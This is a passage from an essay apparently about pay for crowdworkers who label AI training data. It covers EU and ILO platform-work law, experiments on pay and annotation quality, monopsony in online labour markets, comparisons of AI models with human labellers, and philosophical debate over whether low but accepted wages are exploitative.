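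*AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that a worker filed a proposed class action against Mercor in Texas on 8 May 2026. A month later, the company asked the federal judge to send the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator would decide it instead. Companies' arbitration clauses often also require workers to bring claims individually. A worker who is owed $200 may find an individual claim too much trouble, and a decision in their favour wouldn't bind the company in anybody else's case.

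The federal government can bring its own cases, but the Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI in May 2025 without bringing one. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day* reports that a former worker, Chloe Agape, sued Scale AI and its contracting firm HireArt that day, alleging wage theft. Dropping the investigation didn't make the company's pay practices lawful, but it left workers to bring their own claims.

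### The European Union's new presumption

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires member states to presume that a person is an employee when a digital platform controls their work. A platform that disputes this must prove that the person is not an employee. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms and that one in five has the wrong employment status.

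The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and it applies based on where the work is done, so an annotator in Tallinn could benefit even if the platform is in California. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platforms also have to declare work in the country where people do it, which should make it easier for authorities to find cross-border cases.

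Workers still have to show facts that suggest control, which may be difficult for someone who chooses ten-minute tasks from an open list. But in 2020, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who did small paid jobs for a platform, such as photographing product displays in shops, was an employee. He could refuse any job, but the platform's system of levels rewarded frequent work by letting him accept several jobs at once, which could raise his hourly pay. A data company that reserves its best projects for its most active annotators could face the same argument.

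Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), citing the news site EUobserver, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving some platform workers employment status. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia as having put the directive into law.

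Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note that the chamber representing Germany's state governments had called on the federal government to produce one. The European Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them, but such cases take time. Until a country puts the directive into national law, a worker there generally can't enforce it directly against a private platform.

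Unions warned that some countries planned to use the new laws to weaken existing labour law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

The directive doesn't set a wage. A worker who becomes an employee gets whatever minimum applies in their country, which can vary several-fold within the EU. Italy, one of the four countries that acted on time, has no general statutory minimum and relies on collective agreements. An Italian annotator who wins employee status would still need to establish which agreement covers annotation.

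### The new international convention

On 12 June 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first international treaty on platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States, where most of the large American data companies are based, voted against it, as did New Zealand. The UK, where Prolific is based, abstained.

The treaty clearly covers crowdwork. Its definition of a platform worker includes people who work online, regardless of their employment status, and Human Rights Watch lists data labelling as an example. De Stefano (2026) writes in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a simple job board would fall outside the treaty, because a platform has to do more than publish advertisements. Countries may also exclude limited categories of workers or platforms if applying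 the treaty to them raises substantial problems, but they must first consult employers' and workers' organisations.

Its protection on pay depends on status. Article 10 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) has three parts:

1. Countries must ensure that all platform workers receive the pay they are due, on time and in full.
2. Platform workers who are employees must receive at least the applicable minimum wage, not counting tips, and compensation for work expenses as national law provides.
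3. Countries must "give consideration" to extending these measures, notably the minimum wage, to workers who are not employees.

The treaty therefore guarantees a self-employed crowdworker payment of the agreed price, but not that the price is high enough. Someone who agrees to do a nine-minute item for 8 cents has a right to the 8 cents. Even that right may be limited if the contract lets the requester reject work, because a rejected item may not be "due" for payment. If the decision not to pay is automated, the platform has to offer a review where appropriate, with human involvement.

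Subasinghe, the legal director of an international transport workers' union, is more hopeful about the third part. No earlier ILO convention provided for extending a minimum wage to the self-employed, and Subasinghe argues that governments will have to actively consider doing so and report on what they have done. Australia, France, New York City and British Columbia have already extended such protections to some platform workers who aren't employees. But a government can still decide against an extension after considering it carefully, and the treaty doesn't define what counts as a good reason.

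The rules on employment status may help annotators more than the duty to consider a minimum wage. Article 9 requires countries to classify workers mainly by how they work and how they are paid. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that a contract can't make workers self-employed if they can't negotiate a price, find their own clients or decide how to do the work. Many annotators would fit at least part of that description. Eurofound (2026), the EU agency that studies working conditions, stresses that the treaty doesn't ban self-employment or require any particular status.

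The treaty also leaves open whether the minimum wage covers time spent waiting for tasks. Subasinghe says platform workers can spend up to 40 percent of their effective working time unpaid, and argues that older ILO conventions already count time at an employer's disposal as working hours. On that reading, a platform would have to pay an employee who sits at a computer waiting for the next batch. The argument less clearly covers somebody browsing a list of tasks they are free to ignore. The conference had planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time to finish it.

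Under Article 19 of the treaty, the laws of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" govern a worker's terms, unless national laws or international agreements provide otherwise. Someone employed in Kenya by a German platform would therefore usually have a claim to Kenya's minimum wage, not Germany's. A researcher can still choose to pay more on ethical grounds.

None of this is binding yet. The convention will take effect 12 months after the ILO has registered two ratifications, and only in countries that have ratified it. Because it was adopted in June 2026, it can't come into force before June 2027. Campaigns for ratification were still at an early stage in September 2026, when *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of building workers' unions, described union leaders meeting the country's labour minister to ask for ratification.

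## What does higher pay do to the labels and to the supply of work?

In experiments on Mechanical Turk, higher pay got more work done but improved the quality of only some kinds of work. A requester who raises a price to meet a wage floor may therefore not get better labels.

### More work or better work?

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts offered workers different fixed amounts per task and let them do as many tasks as they liked. Better-paid workers did more tasks but didn't do them any better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, since someone on a fixed reward earns most by doing the minimum the requester will accept and moving on to the next task. Mason and Watts's own explanation was that the extra money hadn't made workers feel better paid, since those who had earned more named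 higher amounts when asked what the task was worth.

Higher pay did improve quality in a later experiment. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to find 20 spelling errors inserted into an article. After accepting the task, some workers learned that they would get an extra dollar regardless of how well they did. Others would get the dollar only if they found at least 75 percent of the errors that other workers found. Each group found an average of 1.3 more errors than workers who got only the 50 cents. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about 47 percent of workers earned it. Each additional error cost about 36 cents, compared with 77 cents when everyone got the dollar.

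The results were similar when workers looked for differences between pairs of images. People offered $1.50 did better than people offered 50 cents, and those offered 50 cents plus a $1 bonus for getting 80 percent right did best. The tasks took 8.8 minutes on average, so 50 cents was about $3.40 an hour and $1.50 was about $10.20. The experiment therefore supports raising pay from well below the US federal minimum wage to somewhat above it, but provides no evidence that going from $12 to $20 an hour would help.

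Bonuses made no significant difference when workers transcribed handwriting or recordings of people with strong accents, and workers who spent longer on those tasks weren't more accurate. In the proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more errors for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues suggest running a pilot at fixed pay and plotting time against quality. If slower workers do no better, a bonus probably won't help. Checking forty steps of a model's reasoning is probably like proofreading in this respect, but choosing the friendlier of two short greetings may not be.

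A change in a bonus can matter more than its size. Yin and colleagues gave workers two picture puzzles and offered a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for solving each one. When the bonus was the same for both puzzles, its size had no detectable effect. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, workers' scores on the second puzzle dropped, even relative to workers offered 4 cents for both. A fall from 8 cents to 4 had no clear effect. The analysis included only workers who had noticed whether the bonus changed. A requester whose pilot paid too much should therefore be wary of cutting the price steeply for the same workers.

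Workers' own accounts support paying a decent but not extravagant rate. Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and kept 148 of 207 responses after removing spam and incomplete answers. The median worker wanted at least $12 an hour before accepting a task. Bonuses would increase their effort, said 73 percent of workers, while 49 percent said higher ordinary pay would. But some trusted bonuses only from requesters with a good reputation, because a requester can promise one and never send it.

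Huang and colleagues recommend paying about $15 an hour and warn that paying much more lowers quality. The warning is based on workers' reports. One respondent said that very high pay makes people rush to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them all. Ho and colleagues' experiments couldn't test this because each person did the task once and had no reason to rush. A requester can pay well and prevent rushing by limiting how many items each worker may do.

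Higher pay can also change who does the work, as Aksoy and Nevo (2025) found on Prolific. If the labels are opinions and the pay is too low to attract people with good alternatives, a chatbot trained on those labels will learn the preferences of the people who accepted the pay.

### How a piece rate discourages careful reading

Suppose a requester pays 50 cents to have someone check a long model answer for errors. A careful reading takes four minutes, so it pays $7.50 an hour. Skimming takes one minute and pays $30 an hour. One answer in ten contains an error, which careful readers catch 90 percent of the time and skimmers catch 25 percent of the time.

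If neither reader flags correct answers as wrong, the careful reader gets 99 percent of verdicts right and the skimmer still gets 92.5 percent, because most answers contain no errors. A requester who looks only at overall accuracy could easily miss that the skimmer overlooked three-quarters of the errors.

Doubling the price raises the careful reader's pay from $7.50 to $15 an hour and the skimmer's from $30 to $60. A worker who reads carefully now gives up $45 an hour instead of $22.50, so a higher piece rate can increase the temptation to skim even as it makes pay fairer.

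Ho and colleagues' model of workers' behaviour helps to explain when higher pay improves quality anyway:

expected gain = base pay × chance of getting it + bonus × chance of getting it − cost of the effort

Workers estimate both chances themselves. If they think better work raises those chances, higher base pay gives them more to lose from bad work. But careful and careless workers gain equally from the extra money if they think the requester will accept anything.

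A bonus can restore the incentive to read carefully, but it has to be large when errors are subtle. Suppose a worker has a batch of ten of these answers, one of which contains an error that the requester planted. Reading all ten carefully takes 30 minutes longer than skimming them. If the worker could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, that time is worth $6. Careful reading raises the chance of finding the planted error by 65 percentage points, so the bonus for finding it has to be at least $6 ÷ 0.65, or about $9.23, to make up for the extra time. The requester also needs to withhold the bonus from workers who report false errors, or they will gain by reporting an error in every answer.

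Requesters who don't know the right answers sometimes pay workers for agreeing with each other. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial incentives on Mechanical Turk. According to the researchers' summary on Boing Boing, workers without a special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes added almost half an answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others, and the other rewarded them for thinking about how others would respond.

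Rewarding agreement is risky when most people miss the error. If each of five workers has a 30 percent chance of spotting it, a worker who does will be in the majority only about 35 percent of the time, and will otherwise lose the bonus despite being right. Rewarding agreement is also a poor way to collect opinions, since it pays people to guess what others prefer.

### Rejections and attention checks

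An attention check is a question that anyone reading it should get right, such as one that tells the worker to choose the third option. Requesters use these checks and minimum completion times to decide whose work to discard and sometimes whose to reject.

Workers can easily get around minimum times. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 41.5 percent of workers said they do something else until the minimum has passed. This doesn't improve the labels, and it makes the task look longer than it is, so the requester lacks the accurate timing data needed to set a fair price. In the same survey, 22.4 percent said a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. Huang and colleagues advise against rejecting work based on time unless the speed is humanly impossible.

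Attention checks also catch honest workers. Suppose 20 of 200 workers are careless and 18 of them fail a check, but so do 5 percent of the 180 attentive workers. Those nine attentive workers make up a third of everyone who fails. If the requester uses two such checks and acts only when someone fails both, about 16 careless workers still fail but probably no attentive ones do, assuming the mistakes are independent.

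Honest workers who fail a check should arguably still be paid, because they have spent the time and the requester can discard their labels without withholding payment. In this example, if the task pays $4, paying all 27 people who failed the single check would cost $108 before fees. Rejecting their work would cost each of them $4 and could lower the approval rating they need to get other work. Rejecting too much work can also hurt requesters, since 36 percent of workers in the survey said a requester's approval rate influences whether they start a task.

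One objection to guaranteeing payment is that it invites careless work, and the proofreading experiment supports this. Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single error would be enough to get paid. Those workers found 1.5 fewer errors than workers without that guarantee, so fear of rejection does seem to make people work harder.

However, the guarantee made no significant difference when workers could also earn the dollar bonus for finding 75 percent of the errors. A requester can therefore guarantee the base pay for any honest attempt and use a bonus to reward quality. Offering both cost an average of 96 cents per worker in the experiment, almost the same as offering the bonus without the guarantee. Requesters can reserve rejection for blank or plainly random submissions, and stop inviting people whose work is honest but not good enough.

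Better instructions may prevent some of these disputes. In the survey, 69 percent of workers said that knowing the purpose of a confusing question would have helped them answer it. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, argue that researchers, not platforms, are responsible for good data.

### A buyer's power to set wages

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) found in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* that higher pay attracted few additional workers on Mechanical Turk. If it had attracted many, requesters who paid badly would have struggled to fill their tasks. Monopsony is a buyer's power to set wages. In its purest form there is only one employer, but it can also exist in a market with thousands of employers if workers don't readily leave those who pay less.

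Economists measure an employer's power to set pay with the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the supply of workers rises when the employer raises pay by 1 percent. In a perfectly competitive market, the elasticity would be infinite, because an employer who paid slightly too little would lose every worker. Dube and colleagues estimated it at about 0.1. At that elasticity, a requester who halves the pay loses only about 7 percent of the workers.

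Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which other researchers offered the same task to randomly chosen groups at different prices. Each group could see only its own offer.

| Task | Pay | Workers who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a product review | 3 cents | 357 of 600 (60%) |
| Classify a product review | 4 cents | 351 of 600 (59%) |
| Classify a product review | 5 cents | 371 of 600 (62%) |
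| Think of uses for a brick | Nothing | 68 of 131 (52%) |
| Think of uses for a brick | 5 cents | 52 of 89 (58%) |
| Think of uses for a brick | 25 cents | 82 of 118 (69%) |

The workers in these groups had already asked to hear about future tasks, so they may have been unusually willing to accept whatever they were offered. But Dube and colleagues found a similar elasticity, 0.08, when they analysed how quickly workers took about 645,000 batches of tasks on the open market between 2014 and 2017. They also found an elasticity of only about 0.12 among people who worked more than ten hours on the platform, mainly for money, and were offered further tasks at different prices, so hobbyists don't explain the result.

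Dube and colleagues suggest that workers differ in which tasks they like and had trouble comparing pay across tasks. Mechanical Turk didn't let them sort tasks by hourly wage. Prolific shows an hourly rate, so its workers may respond more strongly to pay.

A low elasticity makes low pay profitable. In the simplest model, a requester who wants to gain as much as possible pays:

wage = value of the work × elasticity ÷ (1 + elasticity)

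If the elasticity of labor supply is 0.1, a requester gains the most by paying one-eleventh of what a label is worth. For example, a requester who pays 10 cents for a label worth $1.10 gains $1 on each. Doubling the pay to 20 cents attracts 7 percent more workers but cuts the gain per label to 90 cents, so the total gain falls by about 4 percent. Dube and colleagues' fuller model also accounts for how many tasks people do once they have started. They calculate that workers received less than 20 percent of the value of their work if requesters fully used their power to set pay.

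### Would a wage floor reduce the work on offer?

In a competitive market, a wage floor above the going rate reduces the amount of work employers want to buy, but under monopsony it doesn't necessarily do so. If a law or platform rule set a minimum of 20 cents for the label worth $1.10, the requester would still gain 90 cents on each one and have no reason to stop buying. Slightly more people would be willing to do the work. The task would stop being worth posting only if the floor were above $1.10.

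The median Mechanical Turk worker earned about $2 an hour. If that was at most 20 percent of what the work was worth, the work was worth at least $10 an hour. By this rough calculation, requesters could have paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 for a typical task, but it is less clear that they could have paid $15. Tasks vary in value, so a wage floor could still eliminate the least valuable ones.

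Dube and colleagues measured how workers respond to pay. They didn't test a wage floor or measure how requesters respond to higher prices. They say only that their results may give an economic justification for policies such as the minimum wages that some research funders had introduced.

Many academic requesters also have a fixed grant, unlike the profit-seeking buyer in the model. Someone with $750 to spend on labels can buy 1,500 at 50 cents each but only about 1,120 at 67 cents. The workers still receive $750 in total and spend a quarter less time earning it. That is good for workers who have another use for the time, but some people may get no work from the study.

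The monopsony estimates also come from a time when requesters had few alternatives to human judges. If an AI model can produce an equally good label for a cent, a human label is worth no more than a cent to the requester, however much the project depends on labels. A wage floor would then shift work to the model. This is much less likely where human judgement adds something the model can't.

### When a model can do the labelling

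Models were already competitive with crowdworkers in 2023. In a 2024 paper comparing the two on scientific abstracts, He and colleagues found that GPT-4 labelled 83.6 percent of segments correctly. The best Mechanical Turk result was 81.5 percent, even though the researchers trained workers, paid them more than $10 an hour by their own estimate, removed poor performers and combined up to 20 labels per segment.

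Each group of 20 workers cost $8.47 per abstract, including Amazon's fee. GPT-4 cost 61 cents, apparently for ten runs, so the five runs that produced its best result cost about 30 cents.

Most workers chose the correct label out of five only 20 to 30 percent of the time, so decent pay alone didn't guarantee good work. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the workers' answers. One method's accuracy rose from 52 to 81.5 percent when they dropped every label from workers they had removed. Adding GPT-4's labels to the crowd's raised the best result to 87.5 percent, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and GPT-4 was better at everything else. But only two of the 16 combinations they tried beat GPT-4 alone.

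GPT-4 is now several generations old. In November 2026, Hartmann published results for more than 40 configurations of newer models on the Reddit pronoun task that the students and crowdworkers did.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best individual, a local student | 95.7% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Majority vote of students and self-described English experts | 86.2% |
| Local students, average | 80.8% |
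| Crowdworkers without claimed expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in English, average | 68.5% |

The crowdworkers earned £15 an hour, which Hartmann describes as very high for Prolific, but they were still much less accurate than the model. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise were no more accurate than those who didn't. The students were more accurate than the crowdworkers, but there were only seven of them and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

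Crowdworkers cost about $41 per 100 comments before discarded work. Hartmann spent far less on the models but gives no figure, arguing that AI companies sell their services at a loss and that the price leaves out environmental costs. This is a reasonable objection to treating the price as the full cost to society, but a requester with a limited grant still pays only the price. People needed one to two hours for 100 comments, while a model needed seconds to minutes per comment.

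Some of the human mistakes led Hartmann to revise the categories. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants called it generic, which made Hartmann realise that the categories were inconsistent. The models tended to follow the instructions as written. This supports having a few thoughtful people try a task early, more than having hundreds label the whole dataset. Accepting the participants' answer on the disputed comments raised the average of the best-performing half by only 1.1 percentage points.

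Paying people to judge answers can be worthwhile even when paying them to write answers isn't. Gienapp and colleagues spent $2,610 on human-written answers to search questions and $23 on the same number from GPT-4o, but they concluded that human comparisons of the answers were reliable and cost-effective relative to GPT-4o's comparisons. They used a model from August 2024, so this may no longer hold.

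Workers can also use an AI model to do the task. A piece rate makes this tempting because it pays the same for a pasted answer as for ten minutes of thought. The 2023 estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used AI models, cited by Huang and colleagues, came from a task that involved summarising text. The rate may have been different for choosing between two answers, which requires no writing.

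This is especially damaging when the requester is using people to check an automatic judge. If the judge agrees with real human verdicts 80 percent of the time, but 40 percent of workers ask the same model and submit its verdict, the measured agreement would be 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100, or 88 percent. The requester would have paid for human verdicts and still overestimated the judge's agreement with people by 8 percentage points.

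Requiring a written explanation used to expose many careless workers, but workers can now have a model write a convincing one. Gienapp and colleagues told workers that their typing would be recorded and checked, then replayed the recordings to look for pasted text, sudden jumps in length and a lack of corrected typos. This method catches pasting, but it requires close surveillance and can't detect someone who reads a model's verdict on a phone and selects the same answer.

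In the 2026 studies described so far, researchers mostly hired people to check a model's judgements or to find out what humans could see for themselves. They paid roughly $9 to $20 an hour, far less than data companies advertised for lawyers and engineers, whose judgements are harder to replace. A requester who now needs people only to check a sample may be able to pay them better. Three hundred careful checks at $1.50 each cost $450, while paying people to label all 1,500 items at 50 cents each would cost $750.

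## Is low pay wrong if workers accept it?

Crowdworkers can ignore any task they think pays too little, so when they do one that pays $5 an hour, their choice is good evidence that it was better than their other options at the time. It doesn't show that $5 was fair, and many of them never knowingly agreed to that rate, because the requester's time estimate was wrong.

### The argument for a floor

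The argument that researchers should pay crowdworkers at least a minimum wage goes like this:

1. Most crowdworkers do the tasks for money, so the tasks are work.
2. Most rich countries have decided that work should pay at least a minimum.
3. Contractor status frees requesters from the legal duty to pay that minimum, but the reasons for it still apply.
4. Research ethics asks researchers to do more for people than the law requires.
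5. Researchers should therefore pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage.

Surveys suggest that money matters a great deal to crowdworkers, though most don't live on what they earn this way. In 2016, the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,370 Mechanical Turk workers, and 25 percent of the Americans said the platform provided all or most of their income. But a small group of more committed workers does most of the work. According to *Fair payment*, a guide for requesters by the workers' group Turkopticon, studies suggest that the most active 10 percent or so of workers did perhaps 80 percent of the tasks. On those figures, each of them did about 36 times as many tasks as each of the other workers. The argument against low pay also doesn't require workers to depend on the income, since a retired teacher who takes a shop job for companionship is still entitled to the minimum wage.

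One reason for having a minimum wage is that someone who needs money this week will accept less than they might get by holding out, and employers can take advantage of that. Anyone who thinks minimum wages mainly destroy jobs will reject this argument, though requesters' power to set pay, described earlier, weakens that objection.

Even supporters of minimum wages accept that some workers are exempt. A self-employed photographer can legally shoot a wedding for the equivalent of $4 an hour. This seems reasonable because photographers set their own prices, can charge more for difficult jobs and keep any profit. Crowdworkers usually can't set prices, so this reason for exempting contractors mostly doesn't apply to them. It applies better to lawyers who can choose between several data companies paying over $100 an hour, but they don't need a wage floor.

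Flexibility is a poor justification for offering low pay, though it helps explain why crowdworkers accept it. Unlike employees, they can stop whenever they like and take next week off without asking, and many value this highly. But an American shop can't legally pay a cashier $5 an hour in return for letting the cashier choose the shifts.

The appeal to research ethics is the weakest part of the argument, because research ethics rules protect people whom researchers study, and the argument starts from the premise that crowdworkers are workers. University ethics boards require researchers to get informed consent and let people leave a study, often where no law does. But a requester could try to escape both sets of duties by arguing that research ethics doesn't cover annotators because they aren't research subjects, and that labour law doesn't because they aren't employees.

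If the reasons for a minimum wage apply to a crowdworker, they apply whether the requester is a university or a company. Research ethics gives university researchers an additional reason to pay that wage, and an ethics committee can require them to do so.

### Why not pay $5, if both sides gain?

Suppose two researchers each need 3,600 comparisons that take two minutes apiece, or 120 hours of work. One has an AI model do them all. The other hires crowdworkers at $5 an hour and spends $600. If those workers could otherwise have earned $4 an hour, they gained $1 an hour, or $120 in total. Few people would blame the first researcher for hiring nobody, so it seems odd to blame the second, who made some people better off.

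Philosophers call the principle behind this objection the non-worseness claim. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if you have a right not to deal with them, you both gain and consent, and nobody else suffers.

Zwolinski (2007), in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation*, similarly defends low-paid factory work in poor countries. He argues that when workers choose these jobs from a few bad options, their choice is strong evidence that they prefer the jobs to the alternatives. Taking the jobs away would therefore probably harm them. It would also override their decision about something central to their lives, such as how to support a family.

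Zwolinski argues that a choice deserves weight even when somebody has unfairly limited the options. If a kidnapper asks a captive which of two meals she wants and then serves the other one, he commits a further wrong by ignoring her preference. Similarly, an activist who thinks poverty has left workers with terrible choices still has a reason not to remove the option they picked.

Zwolinski also questions why firms that help a little get more criticism than firms that don't help at all. In 1996, workers at a Nike plant in Indonesia earned 5,200 rupiahs a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics attacked Nike over the factory workers' pay, but hardly anyone faulted it for doing nothing for the poorer farm workers. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that people in many textbook cases of exploitation give morally valid consent, and that if this consent changes what others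 may do, the transaction isn't wrong.

Most of Zwolinski's practical advice is for outsiders, such as governments and people organising boycotts, so it applies more to a law against $5 tasks than to a researcher deciding what to offer. David Faraci argues in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (2019) that a wage can be wrong even if outsiders shouldn't block the deal. He also points out that Alan Wertheimer, the philosopher who named the non-worseness claim, rejects it.

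A researcher with a fixed budget can also pay more without reducing what workers gain overall. If the researcher with $600 pays $12 an hour instead of $5, the money covers 50 hours of work instead of 120. Workers who could have earned $4 an hour elsewhere now gain $8 an hour instead of $1, which raises their total gain from $120 to $400. Some workers lose, because 70 hours of work disappear, along with the $1 gain from each. If the researcher needs all 120 hours and would cancel the project at $12 an hour, the workers lose the whole $120.

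Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock, in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research*, accept that a boycott would hurt people who rely on crowdwork. They tell researchers to keep hiring and pay more. To make this easier, they built a website where researchers can publicly commit to a fair wage for a particular project. They had found in two surveys that most academic requesters who responded were willing to make such a commitment.

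### What did the workers agree to?

The non-worseness claim applies only if the workers consented, and with a piece rate it's often unclear what they consented to. Johnston and colleagues invent a worker called Dana, who has rent due next week and sees a survey offering $1 for ten minutes' work, or $6 an hour. Dana accepts that rate, but the survey takes nearly half an hour, which lowers it to about $2 an hour. The researcher then rejects the work and pays nothing.

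Dana agreed to work for $6 an hour, not for $2 or for nothing. Finishing the survey doesn't show that Dana was willing to work for $2 an hour either. After 20 minutes, Dana could carry on for another ten and earn $1, or stop and earn nothing. Carrying on made sense, even though Dana might never have started a half-hour survey for $1. A requester who wants to rely on workers' consent therefore has to estimate the time accurately and show workers the real hourly rate.

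Acceptance can also reflect inexperience. In its guide, Turkopticon says requesters who pay very little survive because new workers keep arriving and many workers abroad find the rates acceptable. Of very low pay, it says, "This is not acceptable to the majority of the established worker community." But it also says it is "up to the individual worker to decide how much their time is worth." These statements are compatible because workers can have the right to accept a bad offer and still resent the requester who made it.

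Low pay may also hurt workers who haven't accepted it. Kates (2022), in *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, argues that people who agree to less than a fair wage weaken the position of others holding out for one. A requester who can fill a task at $5 has little reason to offer $12. Kates accepts that the effect may be small when there are plenty of jobs for the people looking.

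A careful requester could meet all these conditions by timing the task properly, displaying the $5 rate and hiring only experienced people who want the work. Anyone who still thinks the pay is wrong has to explain why it is unfair.

### What would make $5 unfair?

Wertheimer starts from the idea that a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. One of Wertheimer's examples is a British shipping case in which the master of a tug offered a tow rope to a vessel in distress for £1,000. The vessel's master agreed because paying was better than sinking, but later sued and recovered £800. The vessel's owner was better off than without a rescue, but worse off than with a rescue at a reasonable price.

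However, the tug's master arguably had a duty to carry out the rescue for a reasonable price, whereas a researcher has no duty to hire anybody. Zwolinski uses this difference to argue that a low wage doesn't violate workers' rights. The critics need another way to explain what the worker should have received.

One possibility is an equal share of the gain. The wage that splits the gain equally is:

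equal-split wage = (most the requester would pay + least the worker would accept) ÷ 2

If a researcher would pay up to $20 an hour for labels and a worker would accept $4, there is $16 an hour to share. At a wage of $5, the researcher gets $15 of it and the worker gets $1, which looks unfair. But judging fairness by this split gives odd results with other numbers.

| Most the requester would pay per hour | Least the worker would accept per hour | Equal-split wage |
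|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4 | $12.00 |
| $20 | $1 | $10.50 |
| $100 | $4 | $52.00 |
| $6 | $4 | $5.00 |

According to this formula, a more desperate worker should get less, and a requester who hardly values the labels can fairly pay $5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme counterexample. Someone sells a bottle of water for $1,000 to a hiker who is dying of thirst and would pay $1 million to stay alive. The hiker gets 99.9 percent of the gain, but most people would say the seller is exploiting the hiker.

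Wertheimer instead compares the price with what people would pay in a competitive market, where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. By this standard, the roughly $2 an hour that typical Mechanical Turk workers earned would probably be unfair if requesters were using their power to hold pay down. But the standard sets no minimum wage. Kates objects that even a perfectly competitive wage can be very low when far more people want work than there are jobs.

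Other philosophers, such as Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder, argue that people who profit from dealing with someone in need fail to respect that person if they don't make sure the person's basic needs are met. This explains why paying $5 seems worse when the worker has rent due than when the worker is a lawyer passing the time. But someone who buys two minutes of labelling can hardly owe the worker a month's rent. The obvious fix is to make each requester responsible for a proportional share, so that two minutes of work costs 50 cents at a living wage of $15 an hour.

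Zwolinski has a good reply to the argument from need. If a worker's poverty creates a duty to help, everyone who could help should have that duty, including a researcher who used an AI model instead of hiring workers. Ignoring poor people doesn't obviously show them more respect than hiring them at low pay. Anyone who bases the wage floor on need alone may have to conclude that the researcher who hired nobody also did something wrong.

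Kates answers the non-worseness claim more directly, with an argument based on who made the product. If I bake a cake alone and offer you a slice, you can't complain that it's small. But if I supply the kitchen and ingredients and you do the baking, the cake belongs to both of us, and I can't decide by myself how much you get. I was free to bake with somebody else or not at all, but that doesn't give me the right to keep nearly all of a cake we made together.

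A researcher and crowdworkers also make a dataset together, using the researcher's model outputs and instructions and the workers' judgements. On this view, the workers have a claim to a share in proportion to their contribution, even if weak bargaining power led them to accept less. The researcher who used an AI model made nothing jointly with these workers, and therefore did them no wrong. The same reasoning explains why Nike could owe more to its factory workers than to poorer people on farms.

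This seems the best of the replies, but it doesn't set a specific wage. Kates leaves open how large each side's share should be, and many academic datasets earn no money to divide. The idea may also apply too broadly. An electrician who wires a laboratory contributes to everything the laboratory produces, yet few people would set the electrician's fee as a share of the value of its discoveries.

A requester can't measure each worker's needs, the least they would accept or their exact contribution to a dataset, but can look up the minimum wage and use it as a rough substitute. Governments usually set it after weighing living costs against the risk of job losses. It isn't always the fair price, but it is a better guide to fair pay than the lowest price a worker will accept.

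### Equal pay for the labels or for the time?

Suppose two people label the same 100 items and give identical answers, but one takes a minute per item and the other takes two. The requester can pay them 30 cents per label, pay them $12 an hour, or pay 30 cents per label and top up anyone who earns less than $12 an hour.

| Method | Fast worker (100 minutes) | Slow worker (200 minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
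| 30 cents per label | $30 ($18 an hour) | $30 ($9 an hour) | $60 |
| $12 an hour | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| 30 cents per label, topped up to $12 an hour | $30 ($18 an hour) | $40 ($12 an hour) | $70 |

Equal pay per label seems fair because the requester gets the same thing from each worker. If one worker is twice as fast as another, paying both the same hourly wage gives the faster one half as much per label and encourages them to slow down. Kates's principle that pay should match contribution also seems to favour paying per label.

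Equal pay per hour seems fair because the slow worker gave up twice as much time. People often can't help being slow, since they may be reading in a second language, using a screen reader or working on an old computer. If the slow worker also catches more errors, the two workers haven't produced the same work, and paying them equally per label is unfair whether fairness means equal pay for equal time or for equal work.

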